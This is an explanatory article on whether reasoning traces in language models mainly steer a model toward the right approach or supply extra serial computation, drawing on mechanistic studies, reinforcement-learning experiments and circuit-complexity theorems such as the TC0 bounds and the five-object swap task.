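# Whether extended reasoning traces in language models steer search or add computation

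## What a reasoning trace is, and how a model computes one token at a time

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Since late 2024, developers have trained many of these models to write at length before they answer. The *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is the text between the question and the final answer. The model typically uses it to restate the problem, try an approach, check the result, and sometimes switch to another approach. Models trained this way are called reasoning models, and they are more accurate on mathematics, programming and other problems with several steps when they write a trace first.

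Researchers disagree about why it rises. Some think the words in the trace mostly steer the model towards the right kind of solution, which it could already carry out. Others think the trace supplies computation that the model cannot do in one go. Still others reject the choice because they think the search for an approach and the computation are too entangled to separate. Judging between these views requires knowing something about what happens each time a model produces a piece of text.

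### One question through the layers

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Finding the correct continuation, Yoko Ono, takes two lookups, or hops, first from the song to John Lennon and then from Lennon to his wife.

The model's software first cuts the sentence into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens and uses vectors of 5,376 numbers (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 62 of them in this model. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design,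 called the transformer, for machine translation, with stacks of six layers.

In each layer, *attention* brings information to each position from other positions in the text. A small network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. The position of "is" can therefore draw heavily on "Imagine" and hardly at all on "of". A mask blocks attention to later positions, so information moves only from earlier text to later text.

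After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. One run through all the layers is a *forward pass*. The software then picks a token, usually by *sampling* (a random draw weighted by the probabilities), appends it to the text and runs the model again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)), where S(k) is the text after k steps, M is the model together with the draw, and ⊕ means "append". This loop produces both the trace and the final answer.

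To find where in the stack the two lookups happen, Biran and colleagues copied the vector at a given layer into a second prompt designed to make the model describe what the vector encodes. In LLaMA 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate person (Lennon, in the example) first became readable at around layer 9, at the position of the song's title. The final answer became readable at around layer 16, at the end of the sentence. These layers are averages over questions that the model answered correctly. The decoding worked in only 56% of those cases for the person and 73% for the answer, so the evidence is partial.

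The researchers then chose questions where the model could answer each hop separately but got the combination wrong. They recorded a vector from a later layer, reran the question, and inserted the vector at an earlier layer. Across six models, this "back-patching" could repair between 32% and 66% of the failures. These figures are generous because a failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers they tried gave the right answer. The researchers attribute the failures to the first lookup finishing too late, above the layers that held the knowledge for the second.

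*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) disputes this layer-by-layer picture. It argues that the inserted vector makes the shallow layers more likely to recall the right entity, which strengthens the signal for the right answer. The repair could therefore work by giving the model extra layers or by improving its odds of retrieving the right item. These two explanations parallel the larger dispute over whether reasoning traces add computation or steer search.

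The models in the 2024 experiment are weak by current standards. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, found that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions when it had to answer immediately. Every model tested was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Newer models can do much more without a trace. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a way to measure this by blocking the trace with prompts and output formats, then recording how long the tasks a model still solves would take a person. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without a trace, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 50% success rate on tasks that would probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes.

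A language model has a fixed number of layers. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on questions of two, three and four hops. They found that the number of layers needed to answer without a trace grew in proportion to the number of hops.

### Which way information can flow

Because of the mask, adding a token to the end of the text changes nothing at the earlier positions. The software can therefore store each layer's keys and values and compute only the new position on the next pass. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the text. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that most of the model's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens in order to limit the memory the cache uses. The cache saves time, but as Levy and colleagues point out, the model could recompute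 everything in it from the tokens.

At each layer, a new position can use only what earlier positions had worked out by the time they reached that layer. At layer 5, for example, it can't use what they worked out at layer 40. Attention therefore carries results forwards through the text and up through the layers, but never back down to a lower layer. Only the sampled token can do that, because it enters the next pass at the bottom. This restriction is central to the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the trace.

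Suppose the model writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" before it answers. The name is then part of the text, so on the next pass the model can use it from the first layer and has all its layers available for the second lookup. This has roughly the same effect as back-patching, but no researcher has to choose the layers.

*Serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of computing steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. If each layer counts as one step, a model with L layers that answers at once has a serial depth of L, however long the question is. If it samples n tokens first, the serial depth can be up to (n + 1) × L. For Gemma 3 27B and a trace of 1,000 tokens, that is 62,062 layers instead of 62. This is the maximum depth available, and a trace containing only pleasantries would use very little of it.

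Reading more text adds very little depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the elementary steps inside the layers and found that one pass through Gemma 3 27B has a depth of at most 11,322 + 20 × log₂(T), where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only 20 steps to a limit of more than 11,000.

Some experimental designs can return a result from the last layer to the first without converting it to a token. Coconut, for example, feeds the last layer's vector back in as the next input. This section describes ordinary transformers, where results return to the first layer only as tokens.

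### How much a token can carry

Gemma's vocabulary has 262,144 tokens, which is 2 to the power of 18, so the choice of one token conveys at most 18 bits. The vector behind that choice has 5,376 numbers of 16 bits each, or 86,016 bits in total, nearly 4,800 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison for a smaller model and gets about 15 bits for the token and 40,960 for the vector. Other vocabulary sizes give similar limits. Based on the sizes listed in *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a token carries at most 15 bits in Mistral Large 2 and 17.6 in OpenAI's gpt-oss.

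A trace of n tokens from a vocabulary of size V can hold at most n × log₂(V) bits. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) uses this formula to compare text with vectors. At 18 bits per token, a 1,000-token trace can hold at most 18,000 bits, about a fifth of the nominal size of one vector.

Both sides of this comparison are upper limits. The numbers in a vector do not all vary independently, and most tokens carry far less than 18 bits. A token to which the model gave probability p conveys −log₂(p) bits. At p = 0.99 that is about a hundredth of a bit, so predictable wording transmits almost nothing, while a token at a point of uncertainty may transmit several bits. Some of that information is random. If the model gives two approaches a 50% chance each, the token that selects one carries one bit, which comes from the random draw but still affects everything that follows.

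*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess models, says that whatever the vector represented beyond the chosen word, such as several plausible next steps, disappears when the model commits to a token. This slightly overstates the loss for an ordinary transformer, because the intermediate results that led up to the token are still in the store, and the upper layers at later positions can attend to them. However, those results cannot return to the bottom of the stack.

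Levy and colleagues compare a model producing a reasoning trace to a person working on a problem at a whiteboard. The person's memory resets completely every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. They would probably write down intermediate results but leave out most of the mental work that produced them, and they might use abbreviations that an onlooker would misread. The board has to contain what the person needs to continue, but it may be a poor record of how they got there.

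### What changes when a trace gets longer

A longer trace changes three things together, which is why the dispute is hard to settle by watching accuracy rise with length.

A reasoning trace increases the number of tokens the model processes. Weng (2025), in the review *Why We Think*, gives the usual estimate of about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training). A model with 27 billion parameters therefore performs about 54 billion operations per token, or 54 trillion for a trace of 1,000 tokens. Each token takes the same amount of computation whether it is part of a row of dots or a line of algebra. The computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training, is called *test-time compute*.

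A reasoning trace increases the available serial depth, the number of steps a model can compute in sequence, provided that the model samples the tokens one after another. Dots pasted in after the question give the model more positions to compute in parallel but barely lengthen the longest chain of steps.

Each token in the trace also changes the text on which the next token depends. Once the trace contains "try induction on n", the steps of an induction proof become more likely and those of a geometric argument less likely. This shift needs no extra depth, since a teacher could have produced it by putting the same four words in the question.

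People disagree about which of these changes produces the gain. Those who think the trace steers search credit the text, while those who think it adds computation credit the processing, mostly the serial processing. They can also support the case for serial processing with theorems about what a single pass cannot compute.

### How models came to write long traces

By 2021 researchers had trained models on worked solutions and on "scratchpads" of intermediate steps. In 2022 others showed that prompting a model with examples of written-out reasoning, or just telling it to think step by step, raised its accuracy on mathematics problems. The long traces of current models come from *reinforcement learning* (RL), which here means that the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1 made the method prominent in late 2024, but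 the company kept its traces and training details private. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in 2025 with visible traces. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how R1's forerunner, R1-Zero, was made by applying RL directly to a *base model*, one trained only to predict text. Training rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting. As it went on, the responses grew longer, the scores rose, and the model began to reconsider earlier steps, often after words like "wait" or "alternatively".

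*Distillation*, a different procedure, trains one model on traces that another model wrote. DeepSeek used it to pass R1's behaviour on to smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Researchers often study these models because they take less compute to run. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), for example, uses two of them.

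The difference matters for any claim about what training added. RL can reward only what the model has managed to sample, though over many rounds the model can drift far from where it began. Distillation can teach a model to produce text that it would almost never have produced otherwise. R1 was trained with two rounds of RL and two of supervised training on example responses, some of them filtered from R1-Zero's output. R1-Zero is the cleaner case of RL alone among the DeepSeek models.

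### Counting success over several attempts

Test-time compute can also go into many separate attempts at the same problem. The standard measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. If the attempts are independent and each solves a given problem with probability p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a test is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A problem that a model solves one time in twenty has a pass@1 of 5%, a pass@20 of 64% and a pass@100 above 99%.

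Two models with equal accuracy can have very different pass@k scores. On a test of two problems, one model might solve each problem half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at ten attempts the first model scores 99.9% and the second still scores 50%. Pass@k gives credit for any correct attempt, even one the model could not tell apart from its failures, so it measures whether the model can produce a correct answer at all. Because no attempt has access to the others, raising k multiplies the tokens processed without lengthening the chain of steps in any one attempt.

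## The case that traces steer the model

In *Reasoning models don't so much think as navigate*, a blog post of 10 April, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026) calls a reasoning trace "not the gas pedal, but the steering wheel". Sloan accepts the common description of reasoning models as applying more compute to a question, but thinks the extra compute goes mainly into thinking in the right direction, and not particularly into thinking harder. Six months earlier, in *Thinking modes*, Sloan (2025) had complained that these models only think longer, which in people is different from thinking harder. The April post adds the view that the extra length serves mainly to steer the model.

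One of the post's four grounds is the power of small phrases such as "but wait" and "actually". Writing "but wait" takes a couple of forward passes, the same as any other two words, so writing it can't involve much intellectual effort. Sloan calls the phrase a sign planted in the ground, pointing towards a kind of document that people find useful. In a worked solution, the words after "but wait" tend to correct something, so once the phrase is in the text, a correction is more likely to follow.

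A trace can also steer a model wrong, and Sloan expects that most readers have seen a model go in circles, repeating "but wait". In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured looping on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They counted a response as looping if any run of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. When the software always chose the most likely token, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model that had supplied its training traces, looped in 4%. The small model looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of its responses to easy ones.

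These loops are weaker evidence for steering than they look. In one of them, the small model kept restating the rule for forming a two-letter word. The researchers gave the text from just before the loop to QwQ-32B, which continued it and made substantial progress, so the solution was still reachable from that text. They think the small model loops because it never properly learned the step that makes progress. Suppose the training traces take the right step 70% of the time and restate a known fact 30% of the time. A model that can't tell the right step from nine others will spread the 70% over all ten, giving each 7%, and restating the fact, still at 30%, becomes the most likely move.

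Sloan also argues that base models can already do what reasoning models do, but take much longer to reach the right region of possible text. They are, in Sloan's words, "fine thinkers, but cruddy navigators". Researchers dispute how far this is true, and the answer depends heavily on how many attempts the base model gets.

The remaining argument for steering is that the forward pass never changes. In the newsletter *Where is it like to be a language model?*, Sloan (2026) argued that "the model" is the forward pass, and that the loop which appends tokens is an ordinary program outside it. A pass cannot detect whether it is inside a loop. If pass 5,000 does better than pass 1, the improvement must come from the text it receives.

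That is right, but the text can contain more than directions. When a model writes "John Lennon" on the way to naming the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it passes on an intermediate result, which "But wait" does not. Running an unchanged pass again on its own output is also how a trace adds serial depth, so this argument is compatible with either view.

### Choosing an approach and carrying it out

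The steering claim becomes easier to test if it is written as a sum over the approaches a model might take to a problem:

P(success) = Σ P(a) × P(success | a)

Here P(a) is the probability that the model chooses approach a, and P(success | a) is the probability that it gets the right answer once it has chosen a. In its strict form, the steering view holds that a trace changes the choice probabilities and leaves the success rates alone. Take a counting problem with three possible approaches:

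| Approach | Success rate once chosen | Chosen without steering | Chosen with steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List every case | 5% | 70% | 10% |
| Count the cases to exclude | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Use a symmetry | 90% | 5% | 60% |

Without steering, the model succeeds 0.035 + 0.10 + 0.045 = 18% of the time. With steering, it succeeds 0.005 + 0.12 + 0.54 = 66.5% of the time, although it is no better at any of the three approaches. The unsteered model would get at least one correct answer in six attempts about 70% of the time, which is what Sloan means by arriving slowly.

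The sum also shows the limits of steering. In this example, steering can't raise the model's success rate above 90%, the rate for the best approach. Steering doesn't help if the model fails with every approach.

Sloan compares a base model with a reasoning model, and both can write out their work. The base model's success rate with the symmetry argument therefore already reflects any calculation it does in text. So the strict claim could be true of what RL adds to a base model but false of what a trace adds to a model that would otherwise answer immediately.

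"Steering" also covers two different processes. A trace can establish early on what kind of document the model is writing, such as a careful worked solution instead of a quick reply. It can also guide a search throughout, with checks, reversals and changes of plan. Sloan's signpost fits the first process, and the post's other image, a GPS map in the dashboard, fits the second. If the first is enough, a few opening words should produce most of the gain. Guiding a search needs the right words at many points. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tests that idea with a hybrid in which a base model writes every token, while signals from a reasoning model trigger particular reasoning behaviours along the way.

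Researchers can estimate the choice probabilities by asking a model the same question many times. *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling* (2025) defines them over the correct ways to solve a problem and uses OpenAI's o3 to group 500 GPT-4o-mini solutions by strategy.

### Forks and locks

Sloan also mentions recent research from Apple on "forks" in the road and "distractors" that lead a model the wrong way. The description fits *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* by Zhang, Bai and colleagues (1 April 2026). A *fork* is a position where several next tokens are plausible and lead to different continuations. For example, a function might begin with a loop or a recursive call. A *lock* is a position where a single token is clearly right, as after "if n ==", but a long tail of unlikely tokens, which the researchers call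 distractors, still holds some of the probability.

Forks and locks need different settings of the *temperature*, T, which controls how random the sampling is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 90% and ten distractors have 1% each, while at a fork the usual approach has 70% and a better one has 30%. A temperature of 0.5 raises the right token at the lock to 99.9% but lowers the better approach at the fork to 15.5%. A temperature of 2 raises the better approach to 39.6% but lowers the right token to 48.7%. A program contains many locks, and even at a temperature of 1, the model would get through twenty like this one without an error only 12% of the time.

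Software usually also discards the least likely tokens before it draws one, but it applies the same rule at every position. Zhang and colleagues show that no ordering of these standard operations can treat forks and locks differently enough to remove the conflict in general.

Their remedy is to train the model on its own solutions to about 10,000 competitive-programming problems. The model wrote one solution to each, with the temperature shifted and the unlikely tokens cut off, and nobody checked whether the programs worked. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. On the hard problems, its score rose from 18.3% to 33.6% and its pass@5 from 31.1% to 54.1%. Changing only the temperature of the original model gave overall scores between 41.3% and 43.5%.

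Another experiment makes it unlikely that the model was learning to program from good examples. The researchers generated the training solutions at a temperature of 2 with no cut-off. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code, and some turned into multilingual gibberish. Training on them still raised the score to 48.1%. The model seems to have already had abilities that ordinary sampling did not fully use, which is close to what Sloan says about base models.

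The researchers also built a toy problem in which every probability is known. The model has to enter one of two good paths, choose correctly at a fork and then get through three locks. Self-distillation raises its best success rate from 8.3% to 13.8%. Their figures imply that, at the best temperature both before and after training, the cut-off leaves only the right token at the locks, so the whole gain comes from the earlier choices. The chance of entering a good path rises from about 47% to 60%, and the chance of choosing correctly at the fork rises from about 18% to 23%. Training lets the model get through the locks reliably at a much higher temperature, and that temperature improves the earlier choices.

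In the paper, distractors are the unlikely tokens at locks, where there is no choice of approach. Sloan's summary instead places them at forks, as wrong choices. A model that writes the wrong variable name has failed to carry out its approach, so removing distractors can raise P(success | a) as well as allow better choices. The paper also studies code generation rather than long traces specifically, and the two Qwen models that do write long traces gained only 3.3 and 2.1 points.

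Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, applied the distinction to long traces. They counted a position as a fork if the most likely token had a probability below 25%, and as a lock if that probability was above 65%. In a typical trace from Qwen3-4B, about 8% of positions were forks and 69% were locks. Words such as "wait", "hmm", "but" and "maybe" often marked the forks.

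The researchers then trained five reasoning models to match the probabilities of a copy that had the full solution in its prompt. Such a copy has little reason to reconsider, and the training penalised words that signal reconsideration. All five models became less accurate. Qwen3-8B fell from 63.5% to 57.8% on average across three mathematics contests. The trained models did about as well as before or better with a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but worse when they could write 32,000 or more. We would expect this if the trace guides a search. But the trained models also wrote much shorter responses at the higher limits, so they had less computation too.

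### Which tokens reinforcement learning needs

If reasoning models are better navigators, RL should act mostly on the tokens that choose a direction. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, looked for those tokens using entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are at a position:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as more tokens become plausible. Of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems, just over half had an entropy below 0.01. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which is about the uncertainty of a coin toss. The most uncertain tokens included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since". The most certain tokens were mostly word endings and fragments of code or formulas.

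Ordinary RL adjusts the model's probabilities at every position in a response. The researchers compared this with a version that used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and average response length in tokens.

| Base model | RL on all tokens | RL on the top 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% (4,022) | 54.2% (5,508) |
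| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% (4,752) | 64.4% (7,628) |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% (5,849) | 70.7% (7,227) |

Training on only the most uncertain 20% of tokens worked at least as well as training on all of them, and it worked better for the two larger models. Training on only the other 80% did markedly worse. RL also left the uncertain positions mostly unchanged. After ordinary RL training, the 14B model still shared more than 86% of its 20% most uncertain positions with the base model. These results fit the idea that RL teaches a model which option to choose at decision points that were already there.

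But the responses also grew longer. The 14B model gained three points while writing 60% more, and the 8B model gained half a point while writing 37% more. Extra length therefore doesn't improve accuracy by itself, but the experiment can't show whether the larger models would have kept their gains at the original length.

A more serious problem is that a token can be uncertain without affecting the direction of the reasoning. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model hesitating between "company" and "company's", which counts as a fork when forks are identified by entropy. More uncertainty also does not mean better exploration. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports higher token entropy in failed attempts than in successful ones.

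Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, identified planning tokens by their function instead. They collected short phrases that recur across many solutions, such as "let's try a different approach", and treated everything else as execution. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. The top 20% in the RL experiment must therefore have included many tokens with no bearing on the approach.

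Their own results still favour steering, with a qualification. Early in training, the models quickly became more certain of their execution steps. Later gains in accuracy accompanied a growing variety of planning phrases. When GPT-4o sorted the models' mistakes, planning and strategy errors had fallen more than the rest.

In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) measured something close to the two terms in the sum and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained small Qwen2.5 models with RL and sampled 64 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, a set of mostly high-school mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each solution contained the necessary steps and, if it did, whether the model had carried them out correctly. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had a valid plan for most problems, and RL mainly improved the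 execution.

The choice of problems may explain part of the disagreement, because most MATH-500 problems have essentially one approach, and RL can't improve P(a) much if the model already finds it. The result still rules out the strict claim as a general account of RL, but it doesn't show that RL added computation. After training, the models' success depended much less on the sampling temperature, which suggests they made fewer random slips, much as the Apple models did at locks.

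### Why direction might take thousands of tokens

Choosing one of a thousand approaches takes ten bits of information, and a single token from Gemma's vocabulary can carry up to 18. But the 32B model trained on high-entropy tokens wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem. The claim that traces mostly supply direction is incomplete without an explanation of what the other tokens do.

If steering only means settling on a kind of document, the length is hard to account for, since a sentence or two should be enough. If it means guiding a search, the model may need to write at length because it can't tell which approach will work until it has tried some. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) puts this into a formula for the chance of completing a proof within K blocks of text:

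s(K) = Σ p(k) × ε(K − k + 1)

The sum runs over k from 1 to K. Here p(k) is the probability that the model first finds a workable strategy in block k, and ε is the probability that it can complete the proof in the remaining blocks, counting block k itself. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of finding a strategy in each block until it finds one, and always needs two blocks to carry it out. It then needs 11 blocks for a 65% chance of success. If the prompt already contains the strategy, it needs two. On these numbers, the model spends most of a long trace looking for a strategy.

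The formula also suggests supplying the strategy and measuring how much text the model still needs. This test assumes that a model executes a supplied strategy about as well as one it found itself.

Some of a trace's length is waste. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, split the traces of early reasoning models wherever the approach changed, and used two other models to judge whether each piece could have led to the right answer. In a check, these judgments were correct about 82% of the time. More than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one promising approach that the model had abandoned. In one response, that approach appeared within the first 411 of 7,681 tokens. Wrong responses were also much longer than right ones and had far more changes of approach.

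In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four models to stay with promising lines of reasoning. The models used 19% to 35% fewer tokens on average, and their accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points. This is hard to explain if traces only add computation, because the models did better with less of it by staying with good approaches they had already found.

The traces kept most of their tokens after this training, though. A model that stays with an approach has to carry it out, and one that drops an approach for a good reason has usually worked far enough to reach a contradiction, so both are calculating in the text. Someone who thinks traces steer the model can count those calculations as part of finding the right approach, but would then have to show that the model could have done them without writing them down.

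## The case that traces add computation

A model could be given five objects in a row and a list of a thousand instructions, each of which swaps the objects in two positions, and asked where each object ends up. The obvious approach is to carry out the swaps in order, so the model doesn't need a trace to find it. The task is hard because each swap acts on the result of the one before, and a model that answers immediately has only a fixed number of layers in which to work through the list.

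People who think traces add computation expect the same difficulty throughout mathematics and programming. Their strongest support comes from complexity theory, which studies how the time, memory or hardware needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists compare transformers with *circuits*. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes bits as input and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its single input. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If every gate runs as soon as its inputs are ready, the depth determines how long the calculation takes.

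A circuit takes inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. *TC0* is the class of problems that such a family can solve using these four kinds of gate, with the same depth limit for every n and a size that grows no faster than some power of n. As the input grows, the circuits can get much wider, but their depth stays within that limit.

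A transformer that answers without a trace also has a fixed depth, since a longer question adds positions to process in parallel but no layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews the proofs that such a model can solve only problems in TC0. The proofs replace each layer with a small circuit and stack the results. The circuits need MAJORITY gates because attention takes averages, which the other gates can't compute at a fixed depth. The proofs also let the precision of the model's numbers grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough to count positions. With constant precision, the model can solve fewer problems, and on long enough inputs it can't tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

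TC0 is still a large class. It includes multiplication and division of long numbers, which people do on paper one step at a time, so a task can look serial even if it doesn't require serial computation.

### Tracking five objects

Suppose the row starts as A B C D E and the list has eight swaps.

| Positions to swap | Row afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
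| 1 and 5 | A E D C B |
| 2 and 3 | A D E C B |
| 4 and 5 | A D E B C |
| 1 and 3 | E D A B C |
| 2 and 4 | E B A D C |

At each step, a model that writes the right-hand column as its trace only has to look up the latest row and the next instruction and exchange two letters, so the thousandth swap takes no more layers than the first.

A model that answers at once has to work out the last row from the list of swaps within its layers. If each layer carried out one swap, the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B could handle at most 62 swaps. The model can handle more by merging neighbouring swaps. The first two swaps in the table move the second object to the front, the fifth to second place and the first to the end, whatever the objects are, so the model can combine them without knowing the current row. Merging all the pairs at once reduces eight swaps to four rearrangements. Another round leaves two,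 and one more gives the answer. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. Longer lists still need more rounds, though, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

Some tasks have a shortcut. Counting the flips of a light switch is enough to tell whether the light is on, because their order doesn't matter. A fixed number of counting stages can also replace step-by-step tracking of up to four objects, but this method fails with five. Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-object problem is as hard as any in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of n. If some TC0 family could track five objects, TC0 would therefore contain all of NC1.

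Most theorists think it doesn't, but nobody has proved this. In August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta listed an even weaker claim as open, that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time are outside TC0. The impossibility results for a single pass therefore rest on a widely held conjecture.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried the five-object task on small transformers that they trained from scratch. Without a trace, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Only the models that wrote out the partial results did well.

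The researchers also trained models to predict the partial results at each position of the input, but did not let them read those results back. These models had the same information about the method and still failed, so the intermediate steps in the training examples do not by themselves explain why the models that wrote the steps down succeeded. In terms of the sum over approaches, writing the steps down raised P(success | a), the chance of carrying out a known approach. On this task, then, the strict steering view is wrong about what a trace adds to a model that would otherwise answer immediately.

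### How much each written step adds

The theorems relate the power of a model to how fast its trace grows with the length of the input, n.

| Length of the trace | What the model can solve |
| --- | --- |
| No trace | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the swaps, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
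| Any power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The results for the two longer kinds of trace come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), which shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. Its layers have no room for the tape, so each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the past moves to find the machine's current position, finds the machine's last visit there, and copies the symbol the machine left.

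This construction needs some idealised parts. Attention must divide its weight equally among the best-matching positions and ignore all the others. Each position attends only to earlier ones, not to itself. The layers must be able to pick out part of a vector before they rescale it, a slight extension of the usual design, and precision again grows with the logarithm of the length. The upper limits hold with or without the changes to the architecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta also report a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can simulate any Turing machine if the trace can be as long as necessary, so the idealised attention matters less to the general claim than it once did.

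Short traces add little or no computational power, which may be surprising, since even a few extra passes multiply the number of layers in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal had left open the possibility of a slight gain, and Li and colleagues ruled out most of it with a counting argument. Suppose the input has 1,024 tokens and the trace has ten tokens, each either 0 or 1. Only 1,024 traces are possible, so a wide circuit can check them all at once, discard every trace that contains a token the model wouldn't have written at that point, and read the answer off the one that remains. This takes many more gates but only a constant amount of extra depth. A trace of 1,000 such tokens has more than 10³⁰⁰ possible versions, far too many for a circuit to check.

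Li and colleagues also proved a more direct version of the claim that traces add computation. A transformer that writes T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates, even if the gates form a single long chain. Each token is the output of one gate. Information attached to each position identifies the next gate and its two inputs, attention fetches those inputs from the text, and the layers compute the result. Once the model writes that result, its first layer can read it, so the model can use its full depth to compute the next gate. This proof uses constant precision, which is more realistic, but it allows a different model for every input length and lets the vectors grow slowly with that length.

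### Dots add width and loops add depth

Dots after the question give a model more positions to compute in. Suppose the question is whether any two numbers in a list of 100 add up to 50. There are 10,000 ordered pairs, so with 10,000 dots the model can assign one pair to each dot, check them all at the same time, and then see whether any check succeeded. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that when the number of dots grows polynomially with the input length, a transformer of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC0.

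*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that constant-depth transformers can do more with pause tokens, such as dots, than without them. But dots can't replace the rows of letters in the swap task, because a token known in advance carries no result back to the first layer, even if the model samples the dots one at a time.

A *looped* transformer adds depth without writing anything, by running the text through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Each round starts from the vectors produced by the previous round. *Looped Transformers* (2026) contrasts the sequential depth added by repeated layers with the workspace added by padding.

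*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a number of loops proportional to log n is enough for the swap task at any length. A written trace of that length is not enough, if the usual conjecture holds. Ten loops and ten written tokens allow about the same number of layers in sequence, but a loop passes on a full vector at every position, so it can carry all the merged pairs into the next round, while a written token passes on only one choice from the vocabulary. The value of a trace therefore depends on how much it can carry from step to step as well as on how many steps it allows.

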